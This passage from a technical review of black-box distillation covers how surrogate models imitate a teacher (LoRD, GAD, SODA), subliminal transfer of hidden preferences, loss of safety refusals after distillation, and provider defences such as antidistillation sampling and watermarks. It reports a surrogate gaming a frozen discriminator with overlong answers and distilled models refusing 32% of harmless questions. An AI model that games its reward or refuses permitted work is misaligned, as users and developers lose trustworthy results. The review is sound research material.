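*Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) looked at questions that surrogates answered correctly before imitation and incorrectly afterwards. On factual questions, the surrogates confidently stated made-up facts, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in the teacher. On reasoning questions, they often reached the right answer, started an unnecessary check and switched to a wrong one. They had learned to write "let me verify" but not to judge the result, since the teacher kept the right answer 89% to 95% of the time when it continued from the same point.

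The surrogate's habits also depend on which part of the teacher's text the developer uses. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on recordings of DeepSeek-V3.2 working at a command line. They cut off each recording after a set number of tokens and gave the surrogate eight attempts at each test task.

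| Tokens kept from each recording | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 78 | 24 |
| About 8,000 | 97 | 25 |
| About 12,000 | 111 | 29 |
| About 16,000 | 110 | 26 |

Surrogates trained on only the beginnings tended to stop too early, probably because their training data contained few examples of the teacher recovering from a failed command. Those trained on the most text took an average of 12.7 steps to finish the tasks they solved, instead of 10.8. Dang and colleagues got better results by training on the beginnings first, and then only on the later stretches to which the surrogate already assigned the highest probability. With 16,000 tokens, this gave 126 successful attempts, compared with 110.

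### Subliminal learning

A teacher can also pass on a preference through text that never mentions it, an effect known as subliminal learning. In the original experiment, Cloud and colleagues had a teacher with a strong liking for a particular animal write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the animal and trained a second model on the rest, and that model came to favour the same animal. The effect did not occur between models that had started from different random weights, which suggested that the teacher and the surrogate had to start from the same weights.

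A short calculation shows why a shared origin should matter. Suppose the teacher and the surrogate both start with weights $\theta_0$, and training on the preference moves the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta$. On any input, the teacher's output then changes by roughly $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the surrogate takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its weights move by $\eta J^\top J \delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

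$$\delta^\top \left(\eta J^\top J \delta\right) = \eta\, \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

For a surrogate that started from the same weights as the teacher, a training step on the teacher's outputs never points away from the change that gave the teacher its preference, whatever the inputs were about. This holds for small changes and a single step. If the surrogate started from different weights, its weights don't correspond to the teacher's, and the guarantee doesn't apply.

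The calculation shows that a shared origin is sufficient under those conditions, but not that it is necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested whether it is necessary, using small open models so that they could vary the starting weights, the order of the pretraining data, the size and the architecture. They trained teachers to prefer an animal, filtered the numbers the teachers wrote, and trained many surrogates on those numbers with different settings. They counted a run as transfer only if the surrogate gave the animal a higher probability than every control surrogate did. The controls were trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

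| What the teacher and the surrogate had in common | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, same data order, different starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
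| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The counts in every row were far above chance, so a shared origin is not strictly necessary for transfer. It makes a large difference, however, and the medians overstate transfer in the weaker rows because they leave out the runs without any. The models tested were also base models, the smallest with 160 million parameters, and longer training that strengthened the preference also made the surrogates worse at modelling language.

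The numbers are more closely related to the preference than they look. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in a teacher's sequences, then built new sequences by drawing every number independently with those frequencies. In the Pythia models, the artificial sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model. In the OLMo models they kept only 5% to 36%, so most of the transfer there must depend on the order or context of the numbers.

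*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that a teacher's benchmark-related behaviour also reached surrogates through number sequences, while a planted habit of refusing on a trigger mostly did not pass through text. The weak results between unrelated models are only partly reassuring for a developer who imitates another company's model, because in two other studies cited by Tang and colleagues, preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary prose. Such prose can carry more hints than numbers. The effect most concerns companies that make small versions of their own models, because they often start from related weights.

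### Whether safeguards survive

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of copying its models and states that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain those safeguards", meaning protections against uses such as bioweapons development and cyberattacks. Anthropic gives no measurement to support this claim. Some published measurements of refusals support it and others contradict it.

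Gudibande and colleagues found that safety behaviour did pass to the surrogates. Surrogates trained on more ChatGPT text gave less toxic replies to prompts that tend to provoke toxic language, as they learned to decline the way ChatGPT does. LLaMA had no training in refusing requests, so it had no refusal behaviour for the imitation training to weaken, and the training conversations came from ordinary users who sometimes asked for things that ChatGPT refused.

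A surrogate that starts as an aligned model can lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests. According to *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), distillation on harmless tasks made such models more useful but more willing to comply with harmful requests, across the model families tested. The template wrapped around each prompt during training made the loss of safety worse. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) reports that a surrogate's safety alignment broke down after it was trained to imitate a medical model using only the text of its harmless answers, with no refusals in the data.

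These findings are compatible if refusals pass to the surrogate mainly when the training text contains them. Anthropic reports that the three companies mostly sought coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, where a model rarely needs to refuse. A surrogate trained on such text would get few examples of refusal and could refuse less often than before, which makes Anthropic's claim plausible for these campaigns. The claim is weaker as a prediction about the finished product, because a developer can still add safety training after imitation. Some safeguards can't pass to the surrogate at all, such as a filter that runs alongside the model, because it affects the text only when it blocks something.

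Imitation can also make a model refuse harmless questions. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned models. The distilled models refused 32.00% of harmless questions about ethics, while the instruction-tuned models refused 0.52%. The distilled models also expressed stereotypes more often (10.50% against 4.91% on harmless prompts), but they leaked private information less often (49.70% against 96.53% in one attack test).

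## Text-only training objectives other than cross-entropy

Cross-entropy trains the surrogate only on text the teacher wrote, so it never corrects the mistakes that build up when the surrogate continues its own text. Researchers call this off-policy training. On-policy training uses the surrogate's own responses, and it is simple when the developer can run the teacher, because the teacher can assign a probability to every token in those responses. With text-only access, the developer needs another way to judge them. LoRD (2024), GAD (2025) and SODA (2026) all use the teacher's stored text to do this.

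### Spreading probability over too many answers

A second complaint about cross-entropy applies when the surrogate is too small to match the teacher. Minimising cross-entropy on sampled text approximately minimises the forward KL divergence, which is large when the teacher often generates text to which the surrogate assigns low probability. This pushes a small surrogate to cover all the teacher's modes, the separate peaks in its distribution, and *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) warns that the surrogate's probabilities can become too diffuse as a result. The reverse KL divergence instead penalises the surrogate for generating text to which the teacher assigns low probability, but not for leaving out some of the teacher's modes.

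*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced GAD, illustrates the problem with a toy experiment. The teacher chooses among ten outcomes, numbered 0 to 9, with probabilities that form several bell-shaped peaks. The surrogate can represent only one such peak and learns only from the teacher's samples. Cross-entropy training spread the surrogate's probability across all the outcomes, while GAD concentrated it on a region that one peak could fit.

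An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the teacher produces outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, produces 6, 7 and 8 with the same three probabilities, and almost never produces 0, 4, 5 or 9. The table compares two surrogates, each limited to a single bell-shaped distribution.

| Surrogate | Average cross-entropy loss | Probability on outcomes the teacher almost never produces |
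|---|---|---|
| Wide bell centred between 4 and 5 | 2.28 | 38% |
| Narrow bell centred on 2 | 14.7 | 1.5% |

The wide bell has the lowest loss possible for a single bell, but its most likely outcomes are 4 and 5, which the teacher rarely produces. The narrow bell nearly always produces outcomes the teacher might produce, but its loss is very high because it gives almost no probability to half of the teacher's outcomes.

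How much this matters for language models is uncertain. According to *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), the two divergences lead to the same surrogate if it is large enough and training finds the best weights, but these conditions rarely hold in practice. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) argues that the reverse KL loses its concentrating effect when the gap between teacher and surrogate becomes too large, although its language-model experiments found no average rise in entropy. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a 546-million-parameter student reached a lower cross-entropy with the forward KL (2.42) than with the reverse KL (2.70). This is weak evidence about the quality of the student's writing, because cross-entropy rewards covering every mode. With only one response per prompt, a surrogate may also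 have the opposite problem of overconfidence, which hard labels caused in the experiments of Wang and colleagues described earlier.

### LoRD: ranking the surrogate's own samples

LoRD stands for Locality Reinforced Distillation. Liang and colleagues designed it to imitate the reinforcement learning that makes chat models helpful, in which people or a reward model rank a model's responses. The developer queries the teacher once for each prompt and then trains in rounds:

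1. The surrogate samples two responses to the prompt.
2. After the next update to the weights, the training program checks how much the probability of each sample has changed.
3. The sample whose probability rose more becomes the positive example, $y^+$, and the other becomes the negative example, $y^-$.
4. The program updates the weights to favour $y^+$ over $y^-$, and the surrogate samples again.

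The idea is that training on the teacher's response also raises the probability of similar responses, so a sample whose probability rises is probably closer to the teacher's response. This signal is crude because training can favor shared wording over shared meaning. If the teacher answered "Bees make honey", training might raise the probability of "Bees make silk", which starts with the same two words, more than that of "They produce honey", which has the same meaning.

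With $y_T$ for the teacher's response and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the loss for one prompt is

$$L = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{P_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{P_\theta(y^+ \mid x)} + \text{clip}\!\left(\log\frac{P_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{P_\theta(y_T \mid x)}\right)\right)$$

The first term favours the better-ranked sample. The second favours the teacher's response over the worse sample, and the clip function limits its size so that no single prompt causes a very large update. If the better sample doesn't pass a threshold for its probability or for the increase in that probability, the teacher's response replaces it. Without the second term, the surrogate would learn mostly from its own preferences, and Liang and colleagues report that training failed to converge.

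The main experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the surrogate, with very few queries. The table gives averages over five runs. Scores are BLEU for translation and CommonGen (writing a sentence that uses a given set of words), and percent accuracy for PIQA (questions about everyday physical tasks).

| Task | Queries | Teacher | Before training | Cross-entropy | LoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
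| Czech to English | 16 | 31.3 | 10.5 | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| German to English | 16 | 37.7 | 13.0 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Finnish to English | 16 | 25.2 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 19.6 |
| PIQA | 64 | 82.8 | 62.2 | 76.0 | 78.5 |
| CommonGen | 64 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 6.4 |

LoRD's lead over cross-entropy is small. On Czech and German translation, the lead is less than the standard deviation of the cross-entropy runs, and on Finnish translation and PIQA it is slightly more. Liang and colleagues found no statistical difference on some tasks, such as summarisation. On two sets of safety prompts, LoRD lowered the measured toxicity more than cross-entropy did, but on one of them its surrogate scored slightly worse than the untrained model on profanity and severe toxicity.

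They also claim that LoRD needs far fewer queries than cross-entropy. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, prompts of $N_Q$ tokens and responses of $N_R$ tokens, they estimate that cross-entropy needs around $V^{N_Q} \cdot V^{N_R}$ queries "to populate the entire text space". LoRD explores responses on its own, so they replace $V^{N_R}$ with a constant $C$. Like their argument about overfitting, this estimate leaves out what a surrogate can learn about one text from another. Even $V^{N_Q} \cdot C$ is at least $10^{100}$ queries for 20-token prompts and a vocabulary of 100,000. In their experiment on Czech translation, cross-entropy closed two thirds of the gap to the teacher with 16 queries.

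On PIQA, LoRD reached its best accuracy with about 87% fewer queries than cross-entropy. This is a single task, though, and the surrogate already answered 62% of the questions correctly before the imitation training.

Even in theory, LoRD has no advantage in the long run. Liang and colleagues state a proposition that cross-entropy, distillation from soft labels and LoRD all bring the surrogate to the teacher's distribution when their losses converge to zero. The proposition fits a teacher with fixed answers better than one that samples its text, because sampling keeps the cross-entropy loss above zero, as explained earlier. It also doesn't cover surrogates too small to match the teacher, the case that motivates most on-policy methods.

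The LoRD paper's measurements of token probabilities don't support its explanation of why LoRD helps, which is that cross-entropy overfits to the teacher's exact words and produces sharper distributions than LoRD. On test examples, the average entropy was 0.269 before training, 0.275 after cross-entropy and 0.122 after LoRD, and lower entropy means a sharper distribution. The KL divergence from the teacher was almost the same for both (0.032 and 0.033). LoRD preserved the order of the candidate tokens better, with a rank correlation with the teacher's probabilities of 0.64, compared with 0.27 for cross-entropy, but the model had already scored 0.68 before this training.

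A simpler alternative is to have the teacher pick the better of the surrogate's two samples. Liang and colleagues tried this on German translation and got a BLEU score of 22.8 at best, compared with 27.1 for LoRD in the same test. One reason is that the teacher may have to choose between two bad translations. Another is position bias, since GPT-3.5-turbo picked the first translation only 33% of the time although the order was random. The teacher also has to answer new queries whenever the surrogate changes, an objection that *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) also raises against a later method that repeatedly queries the teacher for scores.

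### GAD: a discriminator as the source of reward

GAD (Generative Adversarial Distillation) trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell the teacher's responses from the surrogate's. The discriminator starts as a copy of the surrogate with an extra output that gives each response a single score, $D(y)$. For a teacher response $y_T$ and a surrogate response $y_S$ to the same prompt, its loss is

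$$L_D = -\log \sigma\big(D(y_T) - D(y_S)\big)$$

If both responses score the same, the loss is 0.693. If the teacher's response scores 2 points higher, the loss falls to 0.127. The discriminator therefore learns to give higher scores to text that looks like the teacher's.

The discriminator's scores then serve as the surrogate's reward. For each prompt, the surrogate writes eight responses and the discriminator scores them. The program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. It then raises the probability of responses with positive results and lowers the probability of the others. This reinforcement learning method is called GRPO. The discriminator keeps training on the surrogate's new responses as the surrogate improves, so the two models compete. The process needs only the teacher's stored responses, not its probabilities or a shared tokenizer.

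Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove what an ideal discriminator would learn. If $P_T$ is the teacher's distribution over responses and $P_S$ the surrogate's, the best possible score is

$$D^*(y) = \log \frac{P_T(y \mid x)}{P_S(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt and so cancels out. In their example, the teacher writes response A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the surrogate does the reverse. The ideal score for A is then $\log 16$, or 2.77, higher than for B. The average of the log ratio over the surrogate's own responses is minus the reverse KL divergence, so a surrogate that raises its average score against an ideal discriminator is reducing the reverse KL. This accounts for GAD's behaviour in the toy experiment. A real discriminator only approximates that ratio, and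 has to do so from a single teacher response per prompt.

Chi and colleagues collected GPT-5-Chat's responses to about 200,000 prompts from real chat conversations. They trained some surrogates with cross-entropy for one pass through the data and then with GAD for two more, and trained others with cross-entropy for all three passes. GPT-4o then graded the surrogates' answers to 500 unseen prompts from the same collection, on the scale where 50 means parity with GPT-4o's own answers. The table gives the scores and average response lengths in tokens for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

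| Model | Score | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate before training | 50.0 | 322 |
| Surrogate after cross-entropy | 50.6 | 319 |
| Surrogate after GAD | 52.1 | 439 |
| Teacher (GPT-5-Chat) | 51.7 | 329 |

GAD had the highest score for all five surrogates on all four sets of prompts. On the three sets from other sources, cross-entropy often brought no gain or a small loss. On Dolly, one of these three, the 14B surrogate's score fell from 49.1 to 48.2 with cross-entropy and rose to 50.4 with GAD. Human raters also compared GAD's answers with those of the cross-entropy surrogates and the untrained models. In almost every comparison, they preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the other model's less than 30% of the time.

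These scores measure capability, and it is doubtful that GAD also imitates the teacher more faithfully than cross-entropy does. Chi and colleagues found that the 14B surrogates' answers shared more short word sequences with the teacher's after cross-entropy than after GAD, even though GAD scored higher. They interpret this as a sign that cross-entropy memorises local patterns while GAD captures the teacher's overall style. But a faithful copy would have about the same score and response length as the teacher. The GAD surrogate scored higher than the teacher and wrote responses a third longer, whereas the cross-entropy surrogate nearly matched the teacher's length. An effective discriminator should have detected the extra length and penalised it.

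Length could also account for part of the score, since automated judges tend to favour longer answers. Chi and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 50 steps over about 2,400 steps, and for each model they reported the one with the best GPT-4o score within a length limit. Selecting checkpoints with the same judge used for the final score tends to inflate the result, although they did this for the cross-entropy surrogates too. The 14B model was only 1.7 points behind the teacher before this training, so the claim that GAD brought it level with the teacher describes a small gain.

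GAD is harder to train than cross-entropy because the discriminator has to improve at roughly the same pace as the surrogate. When Chi and colleagues stopped updating the discriminator, the surrogate learned to exploit it within about 300 steps by writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens. With a 7B surrogate, skipping the discriminator's initial training cut the score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below cross-entropy. A larger discriminator did worse. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that GAD gained less than other on-policy methods in its tests. It suggests that when the surrogate starts far from the teacher, the discriminator easily tells their responses apart, so its scores differ little from one surrogate response to another.

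Ma and colleagues addressed a related instability. Each update changes the surrogate's responses, and a discriminator trained only on the latest responses can stop detecting earlier mistakes that the surrogate might make again. They therefore drew half of each discriminator batch from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons. This raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over ordinary GAD, depending on the judge and the surrogate.

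### SODA: the untrained surrogate as a bad example

SODA drops the discriminator. Chen and colleagues reason that a small model's untrained answers are nearly always worse than those of a leading commercial model, so a pair of answers to the same prompt already contains a preference. The developer has the untrained surrogate answer every prompt once, then trains it briefly on the teacher's responses with cross-entropy. After this warm-up, the training program applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that usually learns from human choices between two answers:

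$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{P_\theta(y_T \mid x)}{P_w(y_T \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(y_0 \mid x)}{P_w(y_0 \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_T$ is the teacher's response, $y_0$ is the untrained surrogate's, $P_w$ is the surrogate after the warm-up, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start $P_\theta$ equals $P_w$, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training raises the log probability of the teacher's response by 5 and lowers that of the untrained surrogate's response by 5, the loss falls to 0.313. For a 300-token response, a change of 5 averages less than 0.02 per token, so slight shifts at every position can more than halve the loss.

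The gradient shrinks as the gap between the two responses widens, which limits how much any one pair can change the surrogate. Unlike cross-entropy, the loss also directly lowers the probability of specific responses that the surrogate is likely to write.

Chen and colleagues used GAD's dataset and judge. The table gives scores on the chat prompts, where the teacher scored 51.7.

| Surrogate | Before training | Cross-entropy | GAD | SODA |
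|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 51.8 |

Across the four sets of prompts, SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 cases, by an average of 0.9 points. SODA trained the 7B surrogate in about 4 hours instead of 40 and used 27% less memory on each processor.

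SODA's efficiency gain is more convincing than its lead in quality. Chen and colleagues copied the first three columns from the GAD paper and describe the set-ups as identical, but they generated SODA's answers greedily, while Chi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.8. Greedy answers could well earn higher grades, which might explain the 0.9-point lead. Chen and colleagues also list a 14B surrogate but report no score for it. That model would have been the hardest test of their assumption, since its untrained answers scored almost as well as the teacher's. They acknowledge that the assumption weakens as surrogates grow, and put the limit at around 72 billion parameters.

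Chen and colleagues' comparisons between versions of SODA are more reliable, because everything else stayed the same. With the 3B Qwen surrogate, using a different model's answers as the bad examples lowered the score from 49.2 to 48.0, and using deliberately poor answers from GPT-4o-mini lowered it to 47.7. Drawing fresh samples from the surrogate partway through training also lowered it, to 48.5 after 100 steps and 47.8 after 200. They attribute this to the partly trained surrogate's answers no longer being reliably worse than the teacher's.

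So the bad examples have to come from the surrogate, but they can come from an earlier version of it. This is evidence against the stricter argument for on-policy training, that the surrogate needs feedback on what it currently writes. Ma and colleagues' result with older comparisons is also evidence against it, although their method still used fresh responses to update the surrogate.

### Why GAD did badly with 1,000 queries

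In the matched comparison by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, SODA was as accurate as cross-entropy, and LoRD and GAD were less accurate. GAD's responses were also highly repetitive. Differences in data, training settings and scoring could each contribute.

Chi and colleagues used 200 times as much data as Liu and colleagues. They also averaged each update over 256 prompts with eight responses each, while Liu and colleagues put one prompt in each batch on each processor, which made the reward signal much noisier. A discriminator built from an 8B model could probably memorise 1,000 teacher responses. The heavy repetition also suggests that the surrogate was exploiting a poor discriminator, as happened when Chi and colleagues froze theirs.

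Adversarial training is still possible with little data. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) used a discriminator whose only inputs were eight features of a response, including its length, its topics, and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a 3B Qwen surrogate on answers GPT-5.1 wrote for adult or child readers. The table shows how often a judge preferred each surrogate's answers to the untrained model's, excluding ties.

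| Training | 500 teacher answers | 4,000 teacher answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| Discriminator reward only | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| Cross-entropy, then discriminator reward | 65.5% | 85.8% |
| DPO only | not tested | 46.9% |
| Cross-entropy, then DPO | not tested | 82.0% |

With 500 answers, the discriminator beat cross-entropy, perhaps partly because the ratings supply information that is not in the teacher's text. A discriminator with eight inputs can also memorise much less than one with billions of parameters. DPO was useless without cross-entropy training first, which supports the warm-up in SODA.

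The training settings in the matched comparison were probably unfavourable to all three methods. LoRD depends on repeated sampling and ranking, but Liu and colleagues ran it for one round, compared with 512 in the original paper. For SODA, they took the bad examples from the surrogate after cross-entropy training instead of before, which is close to the fresh sampling that lowered scores in Chen and colleagues' tests. SODA also made only about 31 updates at a low learning rate, so it may have tied with cross-entropy only because it barely changed the model. Liu and colleagues also used the same adapter setting for every method and, unlike Chi and colleagues, didn't pick the best saved version of each model.

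The choice of tests explains some of the gap. GAD trains a model to write whole responses, but only one of the six tests, GSM8K, requires writing, and GAD came first on it. Its very low MMLU score alone accounts for about three quarters of its deficit in average accuracy. But the choice of tests doesn't explain the repetition, which a judge of writing quality would probably also penalise.

The choice of judge also matters. Ma and colleagues trained 7B and 8B surrogates on GAD's data and had three judges grade the same answers.

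| Judge | GAD's lead over cross-entropy, Qwen2.5-7B | GAD's lead over cross-entropy, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.9 | 1.7 |

The lead is positive for every pairing of judge and surrogate, so GPT-4o's preferences don't fully explain the original result. But in one pairing the lead is close to zero, and cross-entropy is slightly ahead on two of the four sets of prompts.

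GAD's poor results are most likely due to the small query budget, which makes its updates noisy. The repetition and the unstable training reported elsewhere both fit this explanation, but it is untested because Liu and colleagues didn't include GAD or LoRD when they varied the number of queries. Running GAD with 1,000, 10,000 and 200,000 prompts, and scoring every surrogate with both kinds of test, would answer much of the question.

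## How providers limit imitation, and what they report

Every training method covered so far needs the teacher's responses, so a provider can try to limit imitation by changing what the responses reveal or who receives them. Some measures hide information or alter the text. Others mark the text so that the provider can recognise a surrogate trained on it or identify the accounts collecting it. Most of these measures have drawbacks for ordinary customers.

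### Hiding probabilities and reasoning

The simplest measure providers can take is to withhold token probabilities, which a surrogate could otherwise use as soft labels. This also makes it harder for customers to see where the model was unsure, which low probabilities can show. The protection is limited because enough sampled text contains the same information in a noisier form.

Hiding the reasoning hurts a surrogate much more, as the earlier comparison of full traces with answers alone showed. It also prevents customers from checking how the model reached an answer.

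The model still needs its earlier reasoning when a conversation continues. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that OpenAI encrypts the reasoning and sends it to the customer's program, which returns it with the next request, so OpenAI doesn't have to store it. The customer can't read the encrypted reasoning, but the model processes it in readable form, so the provider also has to stop the model from writing it out.

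### Altering the text so that it teaches less

Antidistillation sampling (ADS), which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the probabilities from which the teacher draws each token. Suppose a surrogate with weights $\theta$ takes one small training step of size $\eta$ on a token $v$. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be its loss on a task the provider wants to protect, such as solving mathematics problems. The step changes that loss by about

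$$\eta\, \nabla \ell(\theta) \cdot \nabla \log p_\theta(v)$$

Tokens with a large positive value make the surrogate worse at the task, so the provider makes them more likely. If $q$ is the teacher's distribution, $\tau$ the temperature and $\lambda$ the strength of the defence, the new distribution is

$$q'(v) \propto q(v)^{1/\tau}\, e^{\lambda \Delta(v)} \qquad\qquad \Delta(v) = \nabla \ell(\theta) \cdot \nabla \log p_\theta(v)$$

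The provider doesn't have the surrogate's weights, so it uses a stand-in model and hopes that other models react similarly. Computing a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary would take too much computation, but $\Delta(v)$ is the rate at which $\log p_\theta(v)$ changes as the weights move along $\nabla \ell$. The provider can therefore estimate $\Delta(v)$ for every token at once by running the stand-in twice, once with its original weights and once with them shifted slightly in that direction.

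The customer receives text from $q'$ instead of $q$. If $\lambda \Delta$ is −0.5 for token A, 0.5 for B and 0 for C, the probabilities of the teacher in the earlier example, at temperature 1, change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.50, 0.39 and 0.12. The customer then gets B, the teacher's second choice, almost twice as often. This is harmless if A and B are synonyms, but not if they are digits in a sum.

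DOGe, also from 2025, changes the model instead of the sampling. The provider retrains the layer that produces the logits, using a loss that mostly rewards good answers but includes a small term that penalizes being easy to imitate. Each response then takes no more compute than before, but every user gets the altered model.

In trace rewriting, the provider first generates an answer normally. A model then rewrites the whole answer, following a prompt designed to keep it correct while making it less useful for training. The provider has to generate the text twice, and the customer can't start reading until the first version is complete.

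Liu and colleagues tested these three defences with their Qwen pair and 1,000 queries. The table gives average accuracy on the six tests without a defence, and the percentage-point change with each defence.

| Training method | No defence | ADS | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62 | −0.83 | −1.07 | −0.34 |
| QEDKS | 63.34 | −3.51 | +0.43 | −0.78 |
| SODA | 57.68 | +0.58 | −0.20 | −0.59 |

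Only ADS against QEDKS had much effect. It also cut that surrogate's fidelity from 0.142 to −0.074, while DOGe raised it to 0.180. Trace rewriting lowered accuracy for all three methods, but by less than a point each time. Two undefended SeqKD runs on the Llama pair with the same budget differed by 2.8 points, so most of these changes could be due to chance.

Liu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how each method uses the responses. The amount of training may matter as much, since QEDKS makes about four times as many updates as SeqKD, with larger steps. A surrogate that barely changes during training learns little even without a defence, so a defence can make little difference.

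The tests probably also hid some of the effect, since trace rewriting targets written reasoning and GSM8K is the only test that requires it. In the trace-rewriting study described earlier, surrogates trained on reworded traces did very badly on GSM8K. So the benchmark is weak evidence that these defences fail, though it is better evidence that a result for one training method doesn't carry over to another. It also doesn't measure how much worse the altered answers are for customers, since Liu and colleagues scored only the surrogates.

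### Sampling that leaves each customer's answers unchanged

Diao and colleagues designed Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling (LADS) to defend against imitation without altering the teacher's probabilities. It controls the random numbers used to draw the text.

To sample a token, the software can draw a number $u$ between 0 and 1. In the example above, it would output A if $u$ is below 0.7, B if $u$ is between 0.7 and 0.9, and C otherwise. Normally, 100 accounts asking the same question get 100 separate values of $u$, which produce about 70 As, 20 Bs and 10 Cs. Under LADS, all 100 accounts can get the same value, such as 0.83, and so all receive B. A developer who pools these responses learns no more than from a single one, and a surrogate trained on them would put nearly all its probability on B.

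A customer with one account sees no difference, because $u$ has the same distribution as before. The provider computes the random seed from a secret key, the prompt's group of similar questions, and the number of questions the account has asked in that group. Asking again changes the count, so it gives a new draw.

Diao and colleagues work out the cost to a developer with $K$ accounts that send $T$ queries each. They bound the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the surrogate's loss on the collected data and its loss on new data. In the simplest case, with no prompts at all, the bound shrinks as

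$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{KT}} \ \text{ with ordinary sampling} \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} \ \text{ with LADS}$$

If a developer sends 1,000 queries from each of 100 accounts, the 100,000 responses are only as useful as 1,000, and the bound is ten times larger. Real prompts differ, and the same random numbers give different text for different prompts, so the loss is smaller and depends on how narrow the developer's range of questions is. Diao and colleagues also tested the method on mathematics, code and image generation, and report that it substantially weakened the surrogates.

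The "lossless" claim applies to each account separately. If thirty pupils each asked the service the same essay question for the first time, they could all get the same essay. The method works only by reducing variety, so it should protect least where the teacher model's answers hardly vary anyway.

### Marks that a surrogate might inherit

A provider can also let imitation happen and try to prove it afterwards. Watermarks make this possible by biasing the teacher's word choice in a secret pattern. A surrogate trained on the teacher's text may pick up the bias, and the provider can look for it in the surrogate's text.

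In the scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding few tokens select a pseudorandom share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, the "green" tokens. The software adds a constant $\delta$ to their logits before sampling. Someone with the key can count the green tokens in a text of $N$ tokens. If the count is $g$, the test statistic is

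$$z = \frac{g - \gamma N}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)N}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.25$, 200 tokens of unmarked text should contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 6. A marked text might contain 110, nearly ten standard deviations more. A surrogate's text has a weaker bias toward green tokens. If only 27% of its tokens were green, the provider would need about 7,500 tokens for the excess to reach four standard deviations.

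The mark also changes the text customers read. If "bowl" is the only green token in the poured-milk example and $\delta = 2$, its probability rises from 0.24 to 0.70, and the probability of "cup" falls from 0.67 to 0.26. The mark has little effect where the model is nearly certain of the next token.

Liu and colleagues used this scheme with those settings to test for "radioactivity", Sander and colleagues' 2024 term for the traces of a watermark that remain in a model trained on watermarked text. They also tested antidistillation fingerprinting (ADFP), which biases sampling towards a pattern meant to survive training. The table gives each detector's p-value, the chance of a score at least as high if there were no mark.

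| Mark | Surrogate's training method | Trained on unmarked text | Trained on marked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radioactivity | SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| Radioactivity | QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |
| Radioactivity | SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |
| ADFP | SeqKD | 1 | 1 |
| ADFP | QEDKS | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| ADFP | SODA | 1 | 1 |

Neither mark gave a usable signal. The second row is the most worrying for a provider that wants to use a mark as evidence, because a surrogate that had never seen the mark got practically the same p-value as the one for the marked text, which would look like overwhelming proof on its own. One possible cause is repetition, since the test treats each token as separate evidence and a model that repeats a phrase also repeats its green tokens.

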